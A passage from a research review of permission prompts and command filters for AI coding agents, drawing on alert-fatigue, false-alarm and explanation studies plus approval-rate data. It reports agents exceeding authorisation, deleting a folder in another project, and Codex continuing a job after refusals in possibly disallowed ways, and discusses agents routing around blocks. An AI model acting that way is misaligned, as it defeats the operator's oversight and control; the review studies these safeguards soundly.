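Alahmadi and colleagues recount how the retailer Target failed to act on a correct alert before attackers stole its customers' card data in 2013. A new security tool had detected the attackers' malware. Staff in Bangalore passed the alert to a team in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Target's staff had also switched off the tool's automatic malware deletion. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that distrust of the tool may have contributed, but the case doesn't establish that.

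*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications and proposes three measurable signs of alert fatigue: the share of alerts that nobody decides on, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly label malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of a shift. Fatigue exists when at least one of these exceeds a limit that the security operations centre sets for itself.

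These measures would work poorly for permission prompts. An operator who approves everything leaves no prompt undecided and never mistakes a harmless command for a harmful one. In the worked example, that operator would also judge about 92 per cent of the flagged commands correctly, because 999 of the 1,089 are harmless, yet would let every harmful command through. A better measure would be the share of harmful commands that the operator rejects, early and late in a session. Because real harmful commands are rare, a tester would have to insert harmless imitations of them.

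The evidence that software can relieve alert fatigue is also limited. Of the review's 87 core studies, only 9 used real alert data from an operations centre or tested a system in operation.

### Correct decisions with wrong explanations

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave twelve analysts at one European security operations centre 30 minutes to judge six cases from their own systems, four of them false alarms and two real threats. The analysts worked alone with their usual tools and wrote a reason for each decision.

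| Outcome | Decisions (of 72) |
|---|---|
| Right decision, right explanation | 22 |
| Right decision, wrong or vague explanation | 35 |
| Right decision, no explanation | 3 |
| Wrong or missing decision | 12 |

The analysts were right 83 per cent of the time, but they would have been right 67 per cent of the time by calling every case a false alarm. They gave both the right decision and a correct explanation in only 31 per cent of cases. For one real threat, some repeated the alarm's name, "Suspected Botnet", or pasted the tool's output. Another analyst wrote, "action was prevented, it is OK".

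Context made a large difference to how well analysts could explain their decisions. All 12 recognised a scheduled security scan, and 8 explained it correctly with the help of a database that listed the scanner. Eleven made the right decision about traffic from software developers that a firewall rule permitted, but only 1 could explain why it was harmless.

These results make it risky to treat an operator's approval as evidence that the operator understood the command. They also suggest how a false reason could spread, since an analyst who copies the alarm's label into the record copies any error in it. Moosmann and colleagues didn't test this, because they never varied the label. Some analysts may have understood more than they had time to write in about five minutes per case. The ground truth is also unclear for one case, which the paper classes as a false alarm but calls a true one in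 a footnote. A single half-hour exercise can't show whether judgement gets worse after hundreds of alerts.

### Splunk's rule for destructive commands

Security teams also write patterns for shell commands. Splunk's *Linux Data Destruction Command*, a rule for the company's log-search software, matches any process named `rm` whose command line contains `--no-preserve-root`. That option turns off a safeguard that stops the common Linux version of `rm` from deleting the root directory, `/`, which contains everything on the machine.

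The rule reads a log of programs that have already started, so it avoids some of the errors that command filters make. A command that prints a sentence about `rm --no-preserve-root` doesn't start `rm`, so the rule ignores it. If the `rm` is inside `bash -c "..."`, Bash starts it and the log records it. The shell replaces any variables before it starts a program, so the log contains their values.

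But the rule doesn't check what the command deletes. It matches this constructed example:

```
rm -rf --no-preserve-root ./build
```

The option has no effect here unless `./build` is the root directory, and the command normally deletes one folder. The alert would report that `rm` ran with a command that "allows for the removal of files from the root directory". That is roughly true of the option but misleading about the command. The alert also includes the full command line, so a careful reader could spot the problem. The rule also misses `rm -rf /*`, which can do as much damage without the option.

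Splunk states, "No false positives have been identified at this time," so some may still exist, and it gives no count of harmless commands tested. The rule is off by default, so fewer users could find one. The option is rare, so false positives may well be uncommon, but `./build` shows that they are possible. An administrator who deliberately wiped a disposable test machine would also trigger the rule without doing harm, although that alarm would be accurate. Splunk provides an empty filter for users' own exceptions.

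### Deciding before the command runs

Splunk's default schedule runs the search once an hour, on events between 10 and 70 minutes old. A match adds to the machine's risk score but doesn't by itself open a case for an analyst. A false positive therefore does little harm, but the search runs too late to prevent the deletion. A permission prompt can prevent it, but stops the agent at every match.

This difference in timing rules out some of the best fixes for noisy alerts. Teuwen and colleagues recommend alerting only when an attack has succeeded, for instance by checking how the server responded, but a command filter has no response to check. They also recommend limiting how often a rule can fire for the same machine, which in a command filter would mean letting later commands through unchecked or blocking them without asking.

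Analysts can also get help. At the supercomputing centre, 65 per cent of successful attacks took more than one analyst to investigate, and one of Alahmadi's interviewees described analysts asking the manager who sat behind them. An agent's operator usually decides alone. Moosmann's analysts also decided alone, but they had minutes for each case and were trained for the work.

The operator has an important advantage over analysts in knowing what the agent was asked to do. Analysts waste time on permitted activity because nobody told them about it, whereas an operator can often recognise a requested force push at once, so accurate alarms about permitted activity are quick to dismiss. Dismissing alarms quickly may also teach the operator to approve without reading. Laboratory experiments on false alarms can test this more directly than these field studies.

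A command filter could, like Splunk, record weak evidence without interrupting anyone. It would log doubtful commands whose effects are easy to undo and prompt the operator only about the others. In the worked example, suppose that 900 of the 999 false alerts and 30 of the 90 true ones concern reversible actions. The operator would then see 159 prompts instead of 1,089, and 38 per cent of them would be justified. The 30 harmful but reversible commands would run, so somebody would have to read the log in time to undo them.

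## Experiments on how people respond to false alarms and wrong explanations

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to take no action when there is no alert. Yamani (2025), in *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, gives the example of a smoke detector. People who leave the building when it goes off are complying, and people who stay because it is silent are relying on it.

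An operator complies with a command filter by rejecting, or at least examining, the commands it flags, and relies on the filter by not checking the commands it lets through. In principle, false positives should reduce compliance and leave reliance almost unchanged. In the earlier worked example, cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its original value raised precision from 8 to 47 per cent but left the share of unflagged commands that were harmful at about 1 in 10,000. An ideal operator would pay more attention to the improved filter's alerts and be as willing as before to leave unflagged commands unchecked, but in real people compliance and reliance are less independent.

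### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students do two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to control a drifting target, and they pressed a key whenever a hard-to-read gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no help. Others had an aid that announced these failures aloud, either perfectly or with errors in 32 trials. Each faulty aid made only false alarms or only misses, and the students knew which to expect.

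| Aid | Alarms that were true | True alarms acted on | False alarms acted on | Time to respond to a failure the aid announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 96% | none occurred | 0.41 s |
| Many false alarms | 40 of 72 | 93% | 35% | 1.69 s |
| Many misses | 8 of 8 | 100% | none occurred | 0.37 s |
| No aid | | | | 0.91 s (unannounced) |

Students whose aid gave many false alarms still acted on 93 per cent of the true alarms, but they took about four times as long to respond as students with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues suggest that these students were checking the gauge before they responded. They were also slower than students with no aid, and worse at telling failures from normal readings. This is a mild form of the cry-wolf effect, in which earlier false alarms make people ignore true ones or respond to them late.

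Reliance also fell. This aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent. But they controlled the joystick worse during silent periods than students with the perfect aid did, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Misses reduced reliance but had no measurable effect on compliance.

The concern about false positives is that operators will approve commands without reading them. A filter's designer might welcome it if operators slowed down and read the command instead. The students had little reason to do the equivalent of approving without reading. Even with the worst aid, more than half of the alarms were true. The screen flashed red or green after every trial to show whether the answer was right, and good performance earned a bonus. A much smaller share of an operator's alerts may be true, and operators usually get no feedback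 on an approval unless something breaks.

False alarms might also do more damage than misses simply because people notice them more. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, using a simulated drone task with 68 people in which both errors were equally noticeable. Both errors reduced trust by a similar amount, but compliance was still lower with the aid prone to false alarms, and reliance was lower with the one prone to misses. The faulty aids were wrong about 30 per cent of the time, a rate that Yamani, who worked on the experiment, calls unrealistically high.

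Outside the laboratory, people see a command filter's false positives but seldom its misses, as with static analysers. An operator's trust in a filter will therefore mostly reflect its false positives, even if its misses do more harm.

### Looking for the cry-wolf effect in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers work with an alarm that warns when two aircraft are about to come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47 per cent were false. Controllers at the facilities with more false alerts didn't ignore more of the true ones or respond to them later, and their aircraft didn't lose the required separation more often. The study therefore found no sign of a cry-wolf effect.

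The controllers were watching the aircraft themselves, so they didn't depend on the alert to notice a conflict and had often begun to respond before it sounded. An operator who follows each step of an agent's work is in a similar position. The laboratory results may be a better guide to how operators respond when they are busy with something else until a prompt appears.

With only five facilities, the comparison could also have missed a modest effect. Some controllers face false-alarm rates above 47 per cent. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts for aircraft en route and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings were nuisance alerts. These estimates were based partly on whether controllers responded, so an alert that a controller wrongly ignored could count as a nuisance. In *The impacts of systematic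 false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 alerts from a system in West Africa and classified 313 as false. Controllers may behave very differently when they can trust almost none of their alerts than when they can trust about half.

### Mistakes that look stupid and mistakes that make sense

In two experiments, people searched for targets with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They trusted the aid less, and disagreed with it more on difficult cases, when it made mistakes they could easily spot than when it failed only on difficult cases. They also did worse overall when the aid made easily spotted mistakes, because they rejected its help where they needed it. It made little difference whether those mistakes were misses or false alarms.

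If the same is true of command filters, blocking `grep "git reset --hard" docs.md` could reduce developers' trust in later warnings. Any developer can see that this command only searches a file. After seeing that mistake, the developer may dismiss the filter's next warning about a long script, which is hard for both the developer and the filter to evaluate correctly. The most noticeable parsing errors are often also the easiest to fix, which gives maintainers a second reason to fix them first. But this argument extrapolates from a visual search task to a different kind of judgement.

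A false alarm with an obvious cause can have the opposite effect. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee (2007) put 64 drivers in a simulator for about 27 minutes. Two groups had collision warning systems that sounded 17 times, 5 of them (29 per cent) for real hazards. In one of these groups, the other 12 were what Lees and Lee call unnecessary alarms, which came when something on the road turned out to need no action, such as a parked car adjusting its position. In the other group, the 12 came at moments that seemed random to the driver. A third group had a system that sounded only for the 5 hazards, and a fourth had no system.

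| Warning system | Share of alarms for real hazards | Trust, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100% | 3.3 |
| Unnecessary alarms | 29% | 3.8 |
| Random alarms | 29% | 2.5 |

The drivers' behaviour matched these ratings. In the hazards that developed gradually, drivers who had received unnecessary alarms braked more often than any other group. Drivers who had received random alarms slowed down less and swerved more than drivers with the accurate system. The groups did not differ significantly in the last hazard, in which a parked car suddenly pulled out, and collisions were rare in every group.

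The two faulty systems had the same precision, so precision can't explain why drivers trusted one and not the other. The systems differed in whether the driver could see what had set off the alarm. This resembles the difference between an overbroad policy and a misreading. An operator who asked for a force push to `my-scratch` will understand why a filter reports a force push, even though the prompt is unnecessary. The same message about `git push origin main && npm install --force` makes no sense until the operator works out how the pattern matched. The experiment gives some reason to think that true descriptions could preserve an operator's trust despite many false positives.

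This evidence is indirect, though. The alarms were tones with no words, so no driver received a false reason, and the unnecessary alarms accompanied a visible event that might deserve some braking anyway. The extra compliance also has a drawback, because drivers who received unnecessary alarms braked more at events that needed no response. An operator who complied in the same way would reject more harmless commands.

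### Habituation to security warnings

Habituation is a decline in a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that. It declined more slowly when the warning's appearance changed each time.

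People may show less brain activity when they see a familiar warning because they recognise it at a glance, and they may still obey it. Some of the same researchers therefore ran a field experiment that measured decisions over three working weeks. Each weekday, 102 students picked three apps from an online store that the researchers had secretly built, installed them on their own phones and ranked them. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students not to install any app that requested one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and the students had passed a quiz on this rule.

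The students saw fewer than five permission lists a day, and over a third of the lists included a forbidden permission. Students rejected 87 per cent of the forbidden apps at the start and 64 per cent by the end. The rate fell to 55 per cent for students whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76 per cent for students whose warnings kept changing in colour, layout or animation.

Some of the decline may have been reasonable, because students learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a forbidden app. But this was equally true of both groups, so it can't explain the 21-point gap between them, which probably came from inattention to a familiar sight. Students were also more likely to reject a forbidden app after a break of a day or more.

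Many coding agents ask more than five questions in an hour, and a much smaller share of their prompts concern anything harmful than in this experiment. These differences suggest that operators might habituate faster than the students did, but the experiment can't establish that because it varied the look of the warnings and kept the share of false ones the same. Changing the look of a permission prompt might help for a while, but moving it around would also make the command harder to read.

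### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic published the largest experiment on permission prompts in August 2026, when it announced that its classifier would replace most prompts by default. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the experiment. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so approval did no damage.

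The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic gives the figures of 800 and 6, and the others follow from the totals. If each command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone.

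The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, about 17 per cent early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random, and the testers who got through 50 prompts may have included more people who approved everything quickly from the start.

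Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it isn't the main reason the testers did so badly. Early in the session, before they had seen many prompts, 83 per cent approved the dangerous command. Fewer false positives might have prevented the later decline, but the testers would still have approved dangerous commands at the early rate.

The setting could have pushed the result in either direction. The testers had no code of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But they knew their work was being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than an operator working alone. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it used the result to argue for its classifier. The study did not vary the share of prompts that were false alarms or the reasons the prompts gave, so it measures how poorly people catch a dangerous command in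 one stream of prompts but does not show which feature of that stream caused them to miss it.

### People who caught more

The figure of 13.6 per cent does not hold in every setting. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went beyond the tasks. Nearly everyone approved one of these, a phone call to confirm a flight, and people blocked 68 per cent of the other 6.

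Several things could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Each prompt described the action in plain language, and supervising the assistant was the whole task. More than a third of the prompts concerned an action nobody had asked for, so the right answer was often "no". Patience doesn't seem to be the explanation, since participants spent only about eight seconds on each decision.

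Another of Yan's groups allows a rough check on whether fewer false alarms improve decisions. For this group, a language model approved 8 of the necessary actions and sent the other 10 actions to people, including all 7 that went too far. The share of prompts that people should have rejected therefore rose from 39 to 70 per cent. People in this group blocked 53.9 per cent of the 7 actions that went too far, slightly less than the group that decided on all 18. With 34 and 44 people in the groups, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the more precise prompts made people more careful. The session had only 18 actions, so it provides little evidence about fatigue over a working day.

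The third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. These people saw about 11 prompts each and approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent among people asked about everything. Yan treats this comparison cautiously, because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action weren't asked about it. Recruitment also continued for this group alone after random assignment had ended. Still, the group that saw fewer prompts had a higher approval rate, the opposite of what a simple account of alert fatigue predicts.

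The prompt's content may matter more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied actions that look harmless until one knows what came before. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice data into `report.csv` and then asks permission to send that file to the auditor, a request that looks harmless by itself.

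Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
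| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The added sentence described the effect of the action, for instance that the program had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It left the user to judge whether this broke the rules.

Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. After adjustment, the sentence reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may have had no effect. Only 20 people used each kind of prompt, and Hossain and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. People took about twice as long with the fullest prompts as with the shortest, and found the fullest ones more demanding. Each volunteer answered 12 prompts, and an operator who answers dozens a day may read them less carefully.

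### When the explanation is wrong

Every description in that experiment was true. Most experiments with false explanations come from research on people who make decisions with advice from an AI system. The system recommends an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and the person accepts or rejects it. The advice and the explanation can each be right or wrong, like a filter's decision and its stated reason.

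People use such advice well if they accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) describes as one common definition of appropriate reliance. An explanation can raise the number of correct decisions without helping people do this, because if the advice is usually right, anything that makes people agree more often will improve their score.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports separately how explanations affected people's responses to correct and wrong advice. People followed correct advice 74.6 per cent of the time with an explanation and 69.9 per cent without one. Explanations did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice. However, the effect of explanations on agreement did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice, so there was no evidence that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

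*In Search of Verifiability* reviews several experiments in which people trusted advice more when it came with an explanation, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. A filter's message might have the same effect. Because "Blocked dangerous command" sounds like a reason, some operators may accept it without checking it against the command. A false reason would then make them more likely to let a block stand, whether or not the block was correct.

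*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) surveys earlier work with conflicting results. Some researchers found that explanations increased trust even when they were incorrect, while others found that nonsensical or largely incorrect ones could reduce it. Part of the disagreement may come from how easily people could see the errors, since people who can't check an explanation have no reason to trust the system less because of them.

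Trust is also self-reported, and it can change without changing what people do. The same survey describes two experiments that measured performance. In one, people identified birds with help from an AI system whose explanations were either correct or deliberately inconsistent with the picture. The incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, particularly among non-experts. In the other, people classified architectural styles with written explanations. Incorrect explanations made people and the system perform worse together, and people also did worse when they later worked without the system. By analogy, an operator who repeatedly sees other commands mislabeled as force pushes might come to understand force pushes less well.

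Lower accuracy could result from two different errors. Some people may have rejected correct advice because the explanation was visibly false, which is the main worry about misstated reasons. Others may have followed wrong advice because it came with an explanation. These errors call for opposite precautions, and to distinguish them, an experimenter has to report decisions separately for right and wrong advice, with each kind of explanation.

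The closest evidence on correct advice with a faulty explanation is earlier research summarized in *AI Knows Best?* (2025). Most participants tried to reconcile the explanation with the decision instead of doubting it right away. They were more likely to question the decision when a visual explanation and a written one contradicted each other. If operators behaved the same way, most would look for some sense in which a false reason was true and leave the block in place.

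Permission prompts differ from these tasks in ways that could change the result. Someone classifying pictures gains little by rejecting the advice, whereas an operator who approves a command gets the agent moving again. The operator may also have written the code and trust their own judgment more than the filter's warning. Google's developers had both reasons to dismiss a warning, and they rejected the correct one about `%s` instead of trying to reconcile it with their code.

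None of these experiments directly tests whether a visibly false reason leads people to override a correct block. A direct test would show people the same harmful command with either a true or a false reason and compare how many approve it. Hossain and colleagues varied how much true information people had, Lees and Lee varied whether the cause of an alarm was visible, and Anthropic varied neither.

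A false reason can do only limited damage among people who rarely reject anything. If operators stop 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's result, a false reason can at worst lead them to approve those commands too, about 14 in every 100. They would have approved the other 86 anyway. People who used the fullest prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment rejected 76 per cent of unsafe requests, so a false reason could have reversed many more correct decisions.

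## What operators and agents do after repeated prompts and blocks

Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. Anthropic had reported 93 per cent in March, but it doesn't explain how it measured either figure, so the difference may not be a trend. Users are much less likely to approve the plans Claude presents, and reject 39 per cent of them.

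Many operators have also reduced the number of prompts they see. The table gives Anthropic's figures, the first as of June 2026. Bypass mode turns off permission prompts.

| What operators did | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrote an allow rule for shell commands by hand | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Used bypass mode, or chose "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Started in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |

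These numbers are consistent with operators having lost trust after too many false alarms and stopped paying attention to the prompts, but also with operators approving harmless commands because they are harmless.

### Rules that allow almost anything

An allow rule for `npm test` removes a prompt with little loss of protection, but a rule for every command that begins with `python` removes nearly all protection, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent of users allow any shell command and another 43 per cent have rules for interpreters such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. Almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one in the first case, and about half did in the second.

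OpenAI saw the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found "a sizable minority of users" who allow every command that begins with `python`, but give no number. They attribute this to frustration with prompts for mundane network calls and simple scripts.

The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had published on GitHub. It found that 14.5 per cent allowed any Python command, 22.2 per cent any `rm` command, and 19.7 per cent any `git push`. Only 1.1 per cent contained a deny rule. Developers normally keep these files out of shared projects, so those who publish them may be less careful than most. Each file also covers a single project, and one person can have many files, so the Python figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's higher one.

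Some broad rules come from Claude Code's own suggestions. UpGuard explains that when a user keeps approving similar actions, Claude Code offers to save a rule, which may cover a command with any arguments. A "don't ask again" approval for a file edit lasts until the session ends, but Anthropic says that one for a shell command is permanent for that command in that project directory. A rule that an operator saved to get through a busy afternoon can therefore still apply months later.

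Narrow rules are also hard to write for Python, because an agent may write a new short program for each job and nobody can list the harmless ones in advance. The operator can either answer every prompt or allow all Python programs.

In 50 recorded sessions with 1,435 tool calls, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) identified 291 calls that went beyond what the user had authorised. In one case, an agent that had been working in `projectA` deleted a folder in `projectB`. "Always allow" didn't prompt the user about any of the 291, because such a rule approves calls without asking, and many of them may have been harmless. The more useful figure is the share of calls that went beyond the case the user had in mind when granting permission, which was about one in five.

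Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews commands, ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### Why 97 per cent could be the right answer

Suppose an operator sees 1,000 prompts, 30 of them for commands the operator wouldn't want. A careful operator rejects those 30. A careless one rejects 30 at random and catches, on average, about one of the unwanted commands. Both approve 97 per cent of prompts. If fewer than 3 per cent of prompts were for unwanted commands, the careful operator would approve a larger share of prompts than Claude Code's users do.

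Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but still takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. They may well do so, but the approval rate adds very little to the evidence from the company's experiment, in which 1,053 testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

The 39 per cent figure for plans shows that these users are willing to say no. But a plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a better one. A command such as `npm test` contains much less to disagree with.

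Users also object often in logs from outside Anthropic. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers agreed to publish, about 69 per cent of them from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back in some other way, such as correcting it or reporting a failure, in 45.7 per cent. Language models did the labelling, and people who publish their sessions may not be typical. Still, these users were clearly paying attention to the agent's work, and they may have decided that individual command prompts are a poor place to check it.

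The approval rate also mixes several kinds of prompt. Claude Code by default asks for approval of shell commands that do more than read, so a prompt for `npm test` can appear even when no rule has detected danger. Approving that prompt counts the same as approving a harmless command that the filter misread, or a harmful one that it stopped for a false reason. The 97 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how many prompts were false positives or how many misdescribed the command.

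One production account, *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), connects a change of settings to the behaviour of rules. In it, an engineering manager at Garner Health recalls the tedium of maintaining lists of approved commands by hand and watching Claude Code reject commands joined by pipes. This sounds like frustration with false positives, though the article doesn't establish that the rejected commands were harmless. Anthropic published the article itself and selected the customers it describes.

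### What operators say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so they are probably less careful than these figures suggest.

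Three quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, an overall approval rate understates how carefully people treat those requests. But the paid testers approved clearly dangerous commands, which is a reason to doubt that respondents do this.

The interviewees said they read prompts less closely because they had seen too many similar ones, were working to a deadline, or relied on a sandbox to limit the damage. One said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Salerno and colleagues don't report false explanations as a reason. Their survey offered answers drawn from the interviews, so it could have missed a reason that none of the 18 interviewees mentioned.

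They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference, because operators may approve out of fatigue or pressure to finish. A filter that learned from such approvals would relax its rules even though nobody had really decided to allow the commands.

An Anthropic study of how much freedom people give Claude Code offers a more favourable reading, in which people have come to trust the agent more and have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve every action automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rises with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

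That would be a change in how people supervise, and it could be explained without a loss of trust in the filter. But the interruptions are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because a new user can stop an action by rejecting the prompt, while someone who approves everything automatically has to interrupt. Experienced users' higher interruption rate therefore doesn't show that they stop more bad actions overall.

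Reviews of finished code show a similar ambiguity. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least 10 code changes proposed by agents. It reports that approval rose over time while scrutiny declined. If the agents' code improved over the same months, some of the extra approvals were deserved.

### Prompts in reports of lost files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that the user's review, or the lack of one, contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the command (some reports fall into both groups). For example, the prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

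The researchers conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. The reports fit that explanation, but accident reports alone can't show whether it is true, because they leave out everyone who allowed everything and lost nothing, and every deletion that a prompt prevented. Also, the complaint about the 31 prompts is that they showed a command without its effects, which is different from describing it falsely.

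### Harm with and without manual approval

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database (one that serves a live system).

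Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. The percentages could therefore differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose, hypothetically, that each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. The monitoring could plausibly flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, for example if a blocked command made a session look suspicious. It could also flag fewer, in which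 case the real advantage of auto mode would be larger than it appears.

Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for their riskiest work. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends reviewing such changes by hand. Manual sessions may therefore have had more chances for production-level damage. A fair comparison would assign similar tasks to the two modes at random and count harm in every session.

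Even then, the result would compare two complete ways of working, so it couldn't show whether manual approval did worse because of false positives, poor explanations or inattention.

### What agents do after a block

When Anthropic's auto mode blocks a command, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to proceed and not to work around the boundary. Anthropic says that a false positive therefore leads to one retry, after which the agent usually finds an alternative, but it doesn't publish a success rate.

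Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, 7 of which were denied. The agent continued by a safer route after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. They report separately that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials in OpenAI's internal use.

These figures combine recoveries from correct and mistaken denials. The operator wants the agent to find a safer route after a correct denial, but after a false positive the agent is replacing a harmless command, and the operator may never learn that the filter was wrong. A high recovery rate makes false positives less disruptive but also easier to overlook.

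Anthropic's Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, or ends the run if no user is present. If errors were independent, the chance that any three given calls would all be falsely blocked would be about 1 in 16 million at Anthropic's own false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, and about 1 in 20 at the 37 per cent measured on vague cleanup tasks.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because an agent often retries something similar. A text rule always blocks an identical command, so an agent that kept repeating a falsely blocked command would reach a limit of three blocks on its third attempt. The operator would then have to approve commands manually again, and operators approve nearly everything.

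Agents may also look for another way to get the result a block was meant to prevent. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the job. He couldn't tell whether it was still keeping to the limits he had tried to set. Part of the problem is that "deny" is ambiguous. An operator who refuses to let an agent read a password file may object only to that step or to anything that needs the password.

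In a small experiment, Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, placed a filter with fixed rules in front of a mock service and ran three coding agents on tasks that tempted them to make forbidden requests. Only one agent made any, in 5 of the 90 runs across all three agents, and the filter blocked every request. These attempts are too few to show much about how agents in general respond to being blocked.

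### Denials that carry no policy message

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent gets no explanation for a block. Their Boundary-Bench adds security restrictions to 89 command-line tasks. The operating system enforces the restrictions, and nobody tells the agent about them. It sees only ordinary errors, such as a refused connection or a message that the file system is read-only.

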